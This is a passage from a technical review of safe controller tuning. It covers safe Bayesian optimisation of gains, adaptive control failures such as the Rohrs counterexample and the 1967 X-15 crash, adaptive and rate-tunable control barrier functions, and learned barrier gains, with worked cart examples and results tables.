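The alternative is to keep the norm and estimate it cautiously. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far to within the noise, and computes the norm of each. Its bound B is at least the average of these norms plus a margin to allow for the finite sample. With high probability, B is at least the norm of the true function, provided that the average norm over all such random functions is also at least that large.

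The 2025 paper instead assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, and it gets a tighter bound. It sorts the random functions by norm, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as the bound. In the experiments, the formula allows the algorithm to discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 random functions.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this guarantee. The random functions amount to a prior belief about the true function, because that function is fixed and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. The guarantee is also modest for a hard constraint. With their settings, the probability that all trials are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, and this bound itself holds with 99 percent confidence.

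The method did better than that in tests. On 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. However, the researchers built these functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test gives little evidence about functions of a different kind. They also tuned two gains on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep balanced. Its performance improved over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

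Both papers also estimate the norm locally, using a separate norm for each small cube around a measurement. This permits larger steps than one norm for the whole space, because a function can be smooth near the trials but vary sharply in the unsafe region, and the search depends only on its behavior nearby. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* instead infers the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples are added.

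The assumption about noise can also fail, for example if a sensor occasionally produces wildly inaccurate readings. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) estimate a high-probability bound on the noise instead of assuming a well-behaved distribution. They test this on a simulated Franka robot arm.

### What a safe trial shows

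All of these proofs are about g(θ), so they protect the machine only as far as g(θ) measures safety. A trial ends after a fixed time, which may be too short for an instability to show. For example, the gains k_p = 30 and k_d = 2 are unstable with a motor lag of 0.1 s. If the cart starts 1 cm from its target, the swing grows to only about 6 cm after five seconds, so the trial counts as safe even though the cart would eventually hit the wall.

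Berkenkamp and colleagues say only that controllers that score above their threshold are "likely to be stable", since an unstable system usually scores badly if the trial is long enough. Longer trials and a score that penalizes growing oscillations both help, but the engineer has to know in advance how slowly an instability might develop.

A trial also tests only one starting state. Gains that are safe when the cart starts from rest can fail when it starts out moving, as in the earlier example with k_p = 1 and k_d = 2.

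The plant can change between trials too. Suppose the search has certified k_d = 0.8, which leaves 12 cm of clearance. Then someone puts a load on the cart that doubles its mass, so each command produces half the acceleration. With the same gains, the cart now goes 9 cm past the wall. LoSBO and the original SafeOpt never remove a setting from the safe set, so 0.8 would stay in it.

The search can account for changing conditions that the engineer can measure. Berkenkamp and colleagues call these conditions contexts and give battery level and weather as examples. The kernel compares both the settings and the contexts, so a measurement with a full battery is weaker evidence about a run with an empty one. The proof requires at least one setting known to be safe in every context that comes up. When there is none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

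Changes that nobody measures are harder to handle. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) adds time to the kernel, so old measurements gradually count for less. This suits slow drift, but the method still needs a known norm bound, which must now also cover how fast the function changes over time. If somebody loads the cart between two trials, no reasonable bound covers the jump. The only protection then is to check again starting from the original safe gains, which may no longer be safe.

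### Gains proposed by other learning methods

Reinforcement learning and language models can also propose gains, but each proposal needs to be checked before it reaches the machine. Tokmak and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with safe search in six simulated tasks, including a moon lander and a four-legged robot. They trained each policy in simulation, then changed the simulation, for instance by adding wind, to imitate the move to a real machine. The trained policy was still safe but no longer optimal. Their algorithm then learned a constant correction to the policy's outputs, consisting of one to eight numbers depending on the task. It improved every policy without an unsafe trial, while SafeOpt often crashed the lander when its norm was set too small.

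When language models propose the gains, the safety checks are mostly simpler. In an example from *When control meets large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 proposes PID gains for a plant with known equations, and a simulation tests them. This catches bad gains only if the equations are right. The paper also describes an online version, in which a language model sees the current gains and the measured performance and suggests new gains while the plant runs. According to the paper, this loop maintains stability, but bad gains show up in the measurements only after they have been running on the plant. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) mentions an earlier system that adjusted a servo motor in this way within fixed safe ranges. Those ranges protect the motor only if someone has shown that every combination of gains within them is safe.

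A certified safe set would be a stronger check. LoSBO's proof holds however the search picks its next trial from the set, so a language model could choose the trials. If the model proposed k_d = 0.4 for the cart after the first run, the program would reject it and return 1.24, the lowest value it can currently allow.

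## Adapting to unknown dynamics during operation

An adaptive controller keeps updating its parameters from the motion it measures, so it can respond if the cart's load doubles in the middle of a run, which a safe search can't do. Engineers have built adaptive controllers since the 1950s, and some early ones failed badly on plants whose dynamics differed from the assumed equations.

### What the classical proofs assume

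Take a plant with a single state,

dx/dt = a·x + u

where a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, x grows by itself. An adaptive controller for it is

u = −k·x, with dk/dt = Γ·x²

It raises the gain k as long as x differs from zero, at a speed set by the adaptation gain Γ. The stability proof combines the state and the parameter error in one Lyapunov function,

V = ½x² + (k − a − 1)²/(2Γ)

which changes at the rate −x². Nobody can compute V without knowing a, but V can't rise, and from this it follows that x goes to zero.

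This guarantee still allows the state to grow large before it settles. With a = 3, Γ = 1 and k starting at zero, a deviation of 0.1 grows to 3.0 before it dies out. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this can happen because such proofs describe the state and the parameter error jointly. The gain doesn't converge to any particular value either. Here it ends near 6, although anything above 3 would be enough.

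The proof also assumes that a is constant, that the plant has no other dynamics and that the controller measures x exactly. If the sensor adds a persistent oscillating error n, the gain k grows at rate Γ(x + n)², which never averages to zero, so k rises forever. In the model this does no harm, because the closed loop is stable for every k above a.

On a real plant it can be fatal. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) gave the standard counterexample in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer assumes the plant dy/dt = −y + 2u, but the simulated plant also contains a faster part that the model leaves out. Under a fixed feedback gain k, its motion depends on the solutions of

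s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the loop is stable only if 31·259 > 229 + 458k, so k must be below about 17, whereas the designer's model has no upper limit on k. At that limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second.

In one of the simulations, the reference is constant and a sinusoidal disturbance at 16.1 radians per second acts on the output. The output first settles near its target, but the disturbance keeps driving the gain up, as n does above, until the loop becomes unstable. Many later designs use projection to keep each estimate within a preset range. This prevents the failure only if the range excludes gains above 17, so the designer must already know something about the fast dynamics to choose the range.

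### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. The third X-15 carried a self-adjusting flight control system, Honeywell's MH-96. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the system needed high gains at altitude and lower ones on the way down. Without a model of the air, it raised its gains until a small oscillation appeared, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and reduced them when the oscillation became too strong.

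On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about 230,000 feet (70 km). According to NASA's account, it came out of the spin in an inverted dive, and the MH-96 then began to oscillate at its limits. The oscillation kept the system from lowering its pitch gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up above 60,000 feet (18 km), killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

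The control system's role in the break-up is well established, but why Adams lost control before that is less certain. The accident board blamed a combination of distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, though nobody could confirm the vertigo. Questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed were still open decades later, when Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reviewed the case for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) use simulations in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* to argue that a later kind of adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, could have kept the aircraft under control. Simulations can't settle that, because the pilot's actions were part of the accident.

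The gain here stayed high when it should have fallen, whereas in the counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues it drifted upward. In both cases, the adaptation rule relied on a signal that no longer indicated what its designers assumed.

### Three ways to allow for an unknown push

For a barrier function, the trouble starts when the plant has an extra term d(x) that the model lacks. The barrier condition then reads

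L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + ∇h(x)·d(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

and the controller can't evaluate the third term.

To keep the algebra short, suppose the cart stands on a conveyor belt that runs towards the wall at an unknown constant speed θ between 0 and 2 m/s. For now, the motor sets the cart's speed u relative to the belt instantly, so

dp/dt = u − θ

With h = p and a barrier gain of γ = 2 per second, a controller that knew θ would enforce u ≥ θ − 2p.

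The simplest approach is a fixed worst-case margin, as for the sloping track. The controller assumes the belt moves at the full 2 m/s and requires u ≥ 2 − 2p. This is safe for every belt speed in the range, but if the belt moves at 0.3 m/s, the cart can't get closer to the wall than 85 cm and never reaches its parking spot at 50 cm. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, also notes that a wide margin can rule out every available input, even where a safe one exists. For instance, if the motor manages only 1.5 m/s, the cart cannot satisfy the worst-case condition within 25 cm of the wall, although it can easily outrun a belt moving at 0.3 m/s.

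A learned correction with an error band lets the cart get closer to the wall. Suppose a model fitted to recent motion estimates the belt speed as 0.3 ± 0.2 m/s. The controller then requires u ≥ 0.5 − 2p, and the cart can get as close as 10 cm. The guarantee holds only while the true belt speed stays within the band. If the belt speeds up to 1 m/s before the model is updated, the same rule lets the cart hit the wall.

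The third approach continually updates an estimate of θ, using a rule that is part of the safety proof. The estimate can be wrong at any moment, as long as the rule corrects the error fast enough to keep the system safe.

### Adaptive barrier functions

Taylor and Ames introduced this approach under the name adaptive control barrier function. (The name is ambiguous. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses it for time-varying functions that modify the barrier condition itself.) Let θ̂ be the estimate of the belt speed, and subtract a penalty for its error from the distance to the wall:

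B = p − (θ̂ − θ)²/(2Γ)

As with V, nobody can compute B. But if B stays non-negative, p does too. Its rate of change is

dB/dt = u − θ − (θ̂ − θ)·(dθ̂/dt)/Γ

If the estimate changes at the rate dθ̂/dt = Γ, the unknown θ cancels and leaves

dB/dt = u − θ̂

so a controller that keeps u ≥ θ̂ keeps B from ever falling. For a plant whose unknown part is −Δ(x)ᵀθ, with Δ known, and a barrier function that doesn't itself depend on θ, the update law is

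dθ̂/dt = Γ·Δ(x)·(∂h/∂x)ᵀ

The condition u ≥ θ̂ has the same flaw as the early barrier conditions that never let h decrease. Taylor and Ames therefore proposed enforcing the condition and adapting θ̂ only within a distance σ of the edge. Lopez, Slotine and How show in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) that this can make the input chatter. On the belt, the motor would stay off until the cart drifted into the strip near the wall, push the cart out once θ̂ exceeded the belt speed, and then switch off again.

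Their robust version allows B to fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. It needs a known bound ϑ on the size of the estimation error, and for the belt it requires

u − θ̂ ≥ −γ·(p − ϑ²/(2Γ))

Since the error is never larger than ϑ, the bracket is never larger than B. So dB/dt ≥ −γB, and the proof from the barrier theorem applies to B. The cart must start with B ≥ 0, which holds if it starts at a distance of at least ϑ²/(2Γ).

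### What a high adaptation gain costs

The margin is the squared parameter error divided by twice the adaptation gain. For an error of 2 m/s, it is 0.2 m at a gain of 10 and 0.02 m at a gain of 100, so a high gain seems preferable.

The belt shows where the margin comes from. Suppose the estimate starts at zero and the belt moves at 2 m/s. The estimate rises by Γ m/s every second and catches up after 2/Γ seconds. If the motor runs exactly at the estimated speed, the cart loses

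½ · 2 · (2/Γ) = 2²/(2Γ)

metres in the meantime, which is exactly the margin.

But the cart's speed relative to the belt must rise as fast as the estimate, so the motor must accelerate the cart at Γ m/s². The original cart's motor delivers 5 m/s². With Γ = 5 the margin is 0.4 m, the same as the braking distance v²/10 from 2 m/s. A gain of 100 requires a motor twenty times as strong, and with a weaker motor the cart drifts further than the margin allows.

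Mirtaba and Cohen (2026), in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, list the usual objections to large adaptation gains: they can excite unmodelled dynamics, amplify measurement noise, saturate actuators and cause unstable oscillations. They also point out that a designer may have no alternative, because the starting condition can be met with a larger initial distance, a better initial estimate or a larger gain, and often the designer can change only the gain.

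### An estimate that doesn't learn

The update law also raises θ̂ at a constant rate regardless of the belt's actual speed, because a higher assumed speed is always safer in front of a single wall. Projection stops the estimate at 2 m/s, the top of the known range, and the controller then assumes the worst case while still keeping the margin. With Γ = 10 and a belt at 0.3 m/s, the cart can't get closer to the wall than 1.05 m, which is worse than the 0.85 m of the fixed margin.

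This is an extreme case. On a track with walls at both ends, the safer direction depends on which wall is nearer, so the estimate would rise and fall. Still, the proof does not require θ̂ to approach θ, and the law does not ensure that it does.

Lopez and colleagues therefore combine adaptation with set membership identification, which keeps a set of all parameter values consistent with the data. If the controller measures the belt speed as 0.3 m/s, accurate to within 0.2 m/s, the set shrinks from 0–2 to 0.1–0.5 m/s. The largest possible error drops to 0.4 m/s, which reduces the margin at Γ = 10 from 20 cm to 8 mm and lets the cart approach to about 11 cm. Lopez and colleagues prove that the system stays safe under such updates as long as the largest possible error only decreases.

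This proof no longer holds if the belt speed changes. If the belt speeds up to 1 m/s, the true speed lies outside the remembered set, and a new reading of 0.8–1.2 m/s does not overlap that set. The empty intersection reveals the change, but a smaller change may go unnoticed for some time.

The belt is also a convenient example because its uncertainty is matched, meaning that the motor can directly cancel the unknown push. If the motor sets the cart's acceleration instead, the belt still changes the position directly, but the motor can counter it only with a delay. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) covers such cases with a family of barrier functions, one for each possible model, and uses the one that corresponds to the current estimate. This choice alone doesn't ensure invariance, so the controller must also adjust the adaptation gain during operation.

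### Filtering the estimate

Mirtaba and Cohen try to keep the small starting margin without passing a fast-moving estimate to the motor. Their high-order tuner computes an intermediate estimate ν with the usual law and a large Γ, then filters it:

dθ̂/dt = βΓ·(ν − θ̂)

The controller uses only θ̂. A smaller β smooths θ̂ more, but the barrier condition then requires a larger extra margin, (2/β)·‖ψ‖², where ψ measures how strongly the unknown parameters affect h. The safety proof requires β to be at least α/Γ, where α is the barrier gain and Γ is a scalar.

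They tested the idea on a simulated plant like the cart, with two unknown parameters, both equal to 10 and initially estimated as zero. The position had to stay within ±1 while the reference varied between −1.5 and 1.5. The starting condition required a gain of at least 228, so they used 250. With β = 0.05, the filtered estimate follows ν at a rate of only 12.5 per second. Both the filtered and the unfiltered controller kept the position within the limit. The filtered one produced smoother commands and used less effort. The method also kept a simulated two-joint arm within its angle limits. For the arm, they adapted a tracking controller instead of the barrier condition, because an unknown inertia would otherwise multiply the input.

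The benefit of filtering depends heavily on the barrier function. On the belt, ψ has size 1, so the extra demand is 2/β. To limit the extra clearance to 10 cm at a barrier gain of 2, β must be 10. With Γ = 100, the filter then has a time constant of one millisecond and smooths almost nothing. In the simulation, by contrast, the barrier function changes little with velocity, which keeps ψ small. The theory also places no limit on the input, so a real motor's limit would need a separate check.

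### Margins that shrink with the observed error

In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) run a reference model in the computer, use an adaptive controller to make the plant follow it, and apply the barrier condition to the model. The safety margin, called an error-based safety buffer, depends on how closely the plant is currently following the model.

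For the belt, let p_m be the position in the model and e = p − p_m the tracking error. The controller adds θ̂ to the motor command to cancel the belt, and the error then obeys

de/dt = −a·e + (θ̂ − θ)

The estimate responds to e, so it can fall as well as rise. If the barrier gain is also a, the buffer works out to 2|e|/p_m, where 2 is the largest possible estimation error, and the model must satisfy

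dp_m/dt ≥ −a·p_m + 2|e|/p_m

The proof follows the difference of two squares. Inserting both relations gives

d/dt (p_m² − e²) ≥ −2a·(p_m² − e²)

so if p_m is at least |e| at the start, it remains so. The true position p = p_m + e is then never negative. The buffer is small when the plant tracks well. With the model 50 cm from the wall and an error of 1 cm, it changes the required speed by only 4 cm/s, and it vanishes as the error goes to zero.

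Fisher and colleagues prove this for barrier functions of any relative degree, and show that safety doesn't depend on a high adaptation gain or on θ̂ converging to θ. A small constant margin remains, but the designer can choose its size freely. A second version of the method covers plants where the strength of the input is also unknown. The proof of the first version assumes constant parameters in a known range, a known linear part of the plant, unknown terms that enter through the input, and full measurement of the state. The final safe set must also be bounded, and wherever the input has almost no effect on the barrier condition, the model must satisfy that condition without help from the input, even with the largest possible buffer. Simulations support the claim of low conservatism, but the belt example assumes a motor that responds instantly. A real motor responds with a lag, and Rohrs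 and colleagues exploited this kind of difference between model and plant.

Kamaldar instead builds the margin into the adaptation law. The composite adaptive barrier function adds three terms:

V_c = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + κ·V(x) + ½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ̂ − θ)

V_c has three parts. The first grows without limit as h approaches zero, the second is a Lyapunov function for the control task, and the third is the parameter error. If V_c stays bounded, the system can't reach the edge of the safe set. The update law cancels the effect of the unknown parameters on V_c and reduces the gap between the measured and predicted rates of change of the state.

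According to Kamaldar's theorems, the safe set is invariant for all constant parameters within a known bound, and this guarantee holds despite any bounded error in the measured rates. The method allows every input that a worst-case barrier function would allow. In simulations of a car with unknown drag, a robot with unknown drift and a drone passing through a narrow gate in a crosswind, the method used about as much of the safe set as controllers with an exact model.

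The cancelling part of the law grows near the edge because it contains the factor 1/(h(1 + h)). On the belt, this factor is 0.5 at a distance of 1 m, about 9 at 10 cm and 99 at 1 cm. The effective adaptation gain therefore rises sharply where the motor has the least room for a delayed response, so the objections to high gains apply here too. Kamaldar also treats the crosswind as constant and leaves slowly varying parameters to future work.

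### Adaptive barriers under changing forces

All of these proofs assume that the form of the unknown term is known, and most also assume that its parameters are constant. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, tested adaptive controllers when such assumptions fail. They propose a competing method, a neural network that learns the unknown force during operation, so they had an interest in the adaptive controllers doing badly, although they report tuning those controllers extensively.

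One method predicts the unknown force with a neural network that is retrained twice a second on the last ten seconds of motion. It then uses conformal prediction to put an error band around the predicted force. Conformal prediction compares recent predictions with the forces inferred from measurements and picks a width that covers a chosen share of the errors, giving newer errors more weight because the force may change. The controller then satisfies the barrier condition for every force in the band.

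In the main simulation, a robot with inertia had to stay outside a sphere of radius 3 m while its reference moved on a circle of radius 2 m inside the sphere. The nominal controller therefore kept pushing the robot against the edge. A hidden force pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. The table gives the share of time the robot spent inside the sphere, followed by its average distance from the sphere, over ten trials.

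| Controller | Pull | Push | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | 0%, 1.61 m | 0%, 2.96 m | 0%, 1.59 m |
| Adaptive, suitable force model, tuned | 0%, 0.10 m | 0%, 0.85 m | 42.5%, 0.28 m |
| Adaptive, unsuitable force model | 91.8%, 0.04 m | 0%, 0.05 m | 46.7%, 0.11 m |
| Neural, approximate band | 0%, 0.16 m | 0%, 0.18 m | 0%, 0.36 m |
| Neural, proved band | 0%, 1.10 m | 0%, 1.45 m | 0%, 2.62 m |

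Pan and colleagues write that the adaptive controller without suitable prior knowledge violated safety under every simulated perturbation, but their table shows no violation under the outward push. This is probably because the unsuitable model treats the force as constant while its direction turns with the robot, so the estimate lags and underestimates the force along the line to the centre. That error is dangerous when the force is a pull toward the centre, but only makes the controller more conservative when it is an outward push.

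The violations also differ greatly in depth. The 91.8 percent figure corresponds to an intrusion of only about 3 mm, while the same controller intruded about 9 cm under the alternating force. Even the suitable force model failed under that force, because its parameter was no longer constant.

The neural controller's guarantee doesn't explain why it had no violations in simulation. Pan and colleagues set the band to cover the true force 60 percent of the time, and in these runs it covered the force 59 to 67 percent of the time, so the force was outside the band for about a third of the time or more without causing a violation. This version also estimates the force from finite differences, an approximation that the proof doesn't cover. The version with the proved band kept the robot much further away and, under the alternating force, was more cautious than the worst-case margin.

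A 38-gram quadrotor then flew around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind, with the target for the band now set at 90 percent. The two adaptive controllers were too close to an obstacle about 53 percent of the time, and the four neural versions 0.38 to 1.43 percent of the time. One neural version, which started learning after only about four seconds of data, came roughly 12 cm too close, a larger violation than that of either adaptive controller. Waiting for 20 seconds of data reduced this to less than a centimetre. The worst-case controller, which estimated its bound from the flight data, violated the limit only 0.06 percent of the time, but it stayed 27 cm from the obstacles on average, compared with 12 to 18 cm for the neural versions.

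## Learning the safety filter's own parameters

Adaptive barrier functions change the filter's estimate of the plant and usually keep the barrier gain γ fixed. Learning can also set γ, which can make a filter much less conservative. However, the safety proof depends on γ, so changing γ also changes which states the proof covers.

### Why the gain is worth tuning

Inside the certified set, the cart's distance p from the wall falls at a rate of at most γp. Moving from 2 m to 0.6 m, close to its parking spot, therefore takes at least ln(2/0.6)/γ seconds. That is 0.8 s with γ = 1.5 and 6 s with γ = 0.2, however strong the motor is. A larger γ saves time until the condition requires more braking than the motor can deliver.

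Kim measured both sides of this trade-off on the simulated robot with inertia described earlier. The filter used the high-order condition with the same gain at both steps. Each table entry gives the percentage of 100 trials with a collision, followed by the percentage in which the program found no feasible input.

| Speed limit | Gain 1 or 2 | Gain 3 | Gain 4 | Gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 50 / 1 |
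| 2 m/s | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 80 / 1 |
| 3 m/s | 0 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 68 / 4 | 82 / 2 |
| 4 m/s | 0 / 0 | 32 / 6 | 63 / 5 | 77 / 2 |
| 5 m/s | 0 / 0 | 30 / 5 | 60 / 8 | 74 / 7 |

There were no collisions at any speed with gains up to 2. At a gain of 5 and a speed limit of 3 m/s, 82 percent of trials ended in a collision. The solver failed in only 2 percent of all trials at this setting, so in at least 80 percent the robot hit an obstacle without a solver failure as a warning. A tuner that measured safety only by solver failures would give this setting a nearly perfect score.

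### Switching to a "safer" gain can cause a crash

A tuner can't change the barrier gain as freely as the nominal gains because, as Kim and colleagues point out, changing it alters both the inputs that the filter allows and the region that the controller can certify as safe. For the cart, that region is v ≥ −γp. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 0.8 m of clearance to be in that region with γ = 2.5, and 2 m with γ = 1.

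Suppose the cart's top speed is 2 m/s, so that both gains are valid. The cart is 1 m from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s, and the nominal controller brakes less than the filter requires. The filter then applies exactly u = −2γv − γ²p, and with γ = 2.5 the equation of motion has the solution

p(t) = (1 + 0.5t)·e^(−2.5t)

which never reaches zero. Now suppose that a tuner wants more caution near the wall and lowers the gain to 1 at this moment. The solution becomes

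p(t) = (1 − t)·e^(−t)

and the cart hits the wall after 1 s at 0.37 m/s.

The lower gain makes the filter brake less. The required braking starts at 3 m/s² instead of 3.75 and falls to 0.7 by impact, although full braking would have stopped the cart within 0.4 m. The program has a solution at every moment, and the barrier inequality holds until the cart hits the wall. This does not contradict the theorem, because the cart was outside the certified set for γ = 1 when the gain was changed to that value.

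As with ordinary gains, proving that each setting is safe doesn't prove that switching between them is safe. For the cart, the certified set grows with the gain, so switching from one valid gain to a higher valid one is always safe. Switching to a lower one is safe only if the new gain is at least |v|/p, which is 2 in this example.

The same thing can happen at the start of a run. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024), in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, tested a wheeled robot with a very low fixed gain, equivalent to about 0.2 per second. It collided in 10.2 percent of 108 trials in one environment and 1.9 percent in another. In some of these trials, the robot started so fast that it was already outside the certified set.

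### Why tests can miss a gain that is too high

Tuning by trial depends on bad gains revealing themselves, and a gain that is too high may not. Suppose the cart comes from far away at a constant speed V, and the nominal controller never brakes. The filter first intervenes at p = 2V/γ. If t is the time since then, the cart's distance from the wall is

p(t) = V·(2/γ + t)·e^(−γt)

and the braking is V·γ²·t·e^(−γt). This peaks at t = 1/γ with the value γV/e, or about 37 percent of γV.

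At 5 m/s with γ = 2, the peak is 3.7 m/s², which the motor can easily deliver, so the cart passes this test from any distance beyond 5 m. But the certified set for γ = 2 also includes a cart 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, where the condition requires 10 m/s². If a sensor first detects the wall at that distance, the filter brakes as hard as the motor allows, then eases off when the required braking drops below 5 m/s². The cart hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s, although full braking all the way would have stopped it just in time.

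Tests of this kind pass every gain up to 2.7 at 5 m/s, while the largest valid gain is 1. More runs from far away don't help, because none of them visits the dangerous states. (Kim's robots also had no collisions with a gain of 2 and a limit of 5 m/s, but they moved in the plane among round obstacles, so this calculation doesn't explain their record.)

### Choosing one gain from whole runs

Preference learning suits goals that are hard to put into a formula, such as how closely a machine may approach a wall before people feel uneasy. A person watches two runs with different gains and picks the better one. The algorithm fits a score to these choices and proposes the next pair. But the person can judge only the runs they see. If every run starts far from the wall, γ = 2 at 5 m/s will look fast and smooth, and the person will have no reason to reject it. Preferences are therefore a good way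 to choose among gains already proved valid, but they can't replace the proof.

Bayesian optimisation tunes parameters using a measured cost instead of relying on a person. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the parameters of a filtered controller into three groups. Control parameters belong to the nominal controller, safety parameters such as γ belong to the barrier program, and deployment parameters such as the solver's error tolerance belong to the software. The paper's search method can adjust any combination of these.

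This is convenient because the best barrier gain depends on the nominal gains and on the goal. In one of their examples, a robot with directly commanded velocity drives past a round obstacle to a target 3 m away. Of three settings, one has the lowest combined cost of position error and effort, while another, with a higher nominal gain, responds faster. All three avoid the obstacle because the barrier function in this example is valid for every positive gain. On the cart, a search over the same two gains could select values outside the valid range.

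Wang and colleagues therefore add constraints to the search and model each one with a Gaussian process. Their method does not need the Lipschitz constant that some safe searches require, but its confidence bounds include the norm of each constraint function, which Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to calculate. They also fix the starting state, so each trial tests a gain from that state only. The coasting cart shows that such a trial can reveal little about the rest of the certified set.

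### Letting a neural network set the gain

A fixed gain has to suit the worst situation the machine will meet. A neural network can instead use the current state and the obstacles to compute a new gain at every step.

One way to train such a network is to make the barrier program its last layer. BarrierNet, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, works like this. Training needs to know how the final input changes when the gain changes, and this can be calculated from the program's solution. For the cart, while the filter is overriding the nominal controller,

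du/dγ = −2·(v + γp)

The bracket is positive inside the certified set, so a higher gain always means less braking there. When the filter isn't intervening, the input doesn't depend on γ, so the network learns nothing about the gain from those moments.

The layer enforces the barrier condition with whatever gains the network outputs, but this doesn't ensure that the gains are valid. Kim and colleagues built their own version of BarrierNet for a comparison. They discarded every failed run and trained the network to imitate the rest. During training, the program had slack and no hard input limits, because otherwise some batches of training data would have had no usable solution. They applied the limits only when testing the robot. The network therefore had little chance to learn that some gains require more than the actuators can deliver, and it failed often. Because training omitted those limits,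 the results are weaker evidence of what a differentiable layer could achieve with them.

Reinforcement learning treats the gain as an action and rewards the learner for progress. Researchers have used it to set gains for groups of robots and for single robots in unknown surroundings. A penalty for collisions discourages bad gains but does not rule them out. A learner trained only on carts coasting in from far away would never incur the penalty at γ = 2 and 5 m/s. Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that the safety guarantees for earlier learning methods of this kind rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited inputs or a perfectly trained model.

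They also object that these networks output a single gain with no indication of how reliable it is. This is a serious drawback when the gain belongs to the filter, because nothing downstream corrects the filter's output.

### Letting the gain change by a rule

The gain can also be a variable in the barrier program. Optimal-decay methods optimize it together with the input and penalize deviation from a preferred value. Inside the safe set, this removes most cases where the program has no solution, but it doesn't guarantee that the solution is safe. For example, when the cart is 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, a collision is already unavoidable. With γ = 12, the required input is 2·12·3 − 144·0.5 = 0, so the condition is satisfied without any braking.

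In the 2024 tests, an optimal-decay controller with a predictive planner collided in 13 percent of trials in the first environment and 1.9 percent in the second. The version with a one-step program had no collisions in the first environment but never reached the goal there, and it collided in 76.9 percent of trials in the second. According to Kim and colleagues, the version with the planner collided because optimal decay ensures a solution at the present step but not lasting safety.

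Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, treat the gain as a quantity with its own dynamics and include its rate of change in the safety condition. For the cart, ψ = v + γp now changes for an additional reason, because γ changes, and the condition becomes

u ≥ −2γv − γ²p − (dγ/dt)·p

Lowering the gain makes the last term positive, so the filter has to brake harder while the gain falls. In the earlier example, with the cart 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s and γ = 2.5, the filter already needs 3.75 of the available 5 m/s² of braking. At that point, the gain can therefore fall at a rate of at most 1.25 s⁻². An instant drop to 1 would need infinite braking. The cart crashed because its filter used the formula for a constant gain, which omits this term.

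If the motor can always deliver the larger input, the cart stays in the certified set even as that set shrinks. It is hard to find a rule for γ that keeps this input within the motor's limits, especially when several barrier conditions apply at once. Parwana and Panagou derive conditions on the gains' rate of change under which at least one allowed input still satisfies all the constraints. An engineer can propose any update rule, even a rough heuristic, and the method replaces it with the nearest rule that meets these conditions, wherever the conditions are well defined.

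The earlier example of a robot in a corridor shows what this can achieve. Suppose both obstacles approach at 1 m/s, the left one from 0.4 m away and the right one from 1 m. With both gains at 1, the left obstacle requires a velocity u ≥ 0.6 and the right one requires u ≤ 0, so no velocity satisfies both. Raising the gain for the right obstacle to 2 changes its limit to u ≤ 1, so the robot can move right at 0.6 m/s. But the obstacles are 1.4 m apart and will meet in 0.7 s, and no choice of gains can prevent that.

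For groups of robots, Parwana and Panagou propose a rule in which each robot computes a trust factor for each neighbor, based on how easily it can currently satisfy the constraint for that neighbor. It uses this factor to adjust the gain for that neighbor, so it can be less cautious towards robots that cooperate. Kim and colleagues regard the systematic design of such rules as an open problem.

### Scoring candidate gains instead of predicting one

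Kim and colleagues' own method is Online Adaptive CBF (OA-CBF). Its neural networks predict what would happen with each of many candidate gains, rather than outputting a gain. The algorithm discards a candidate if the predicted outcome is bad or the prediction is unreliable.

At each update, OA-CBF samples gains around the current one. It first rejects any gain whose certified set doesn't contain the current state. For the cart at 1 m and 2 m/s, this removes every gain below 2.

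Three neural networks then predict two numbers for each remaining gain, the risk of the coming run and the time the robot would spend moving too slowly towards its goal. The risk is based on b, the amount by which the barrier condition is satisfied. For the cart, b = u + 2γv + γ²p. Its basic form is the largest value of

λ₁·e^(−λ₂·b)

along the run, with positive constants λ₁ and λ₂. A risk of at most λ₁ means that b never becomes negative. The full formula can add to the risk of obstacles that are close and straight ahead, but it never reduces the basic value.

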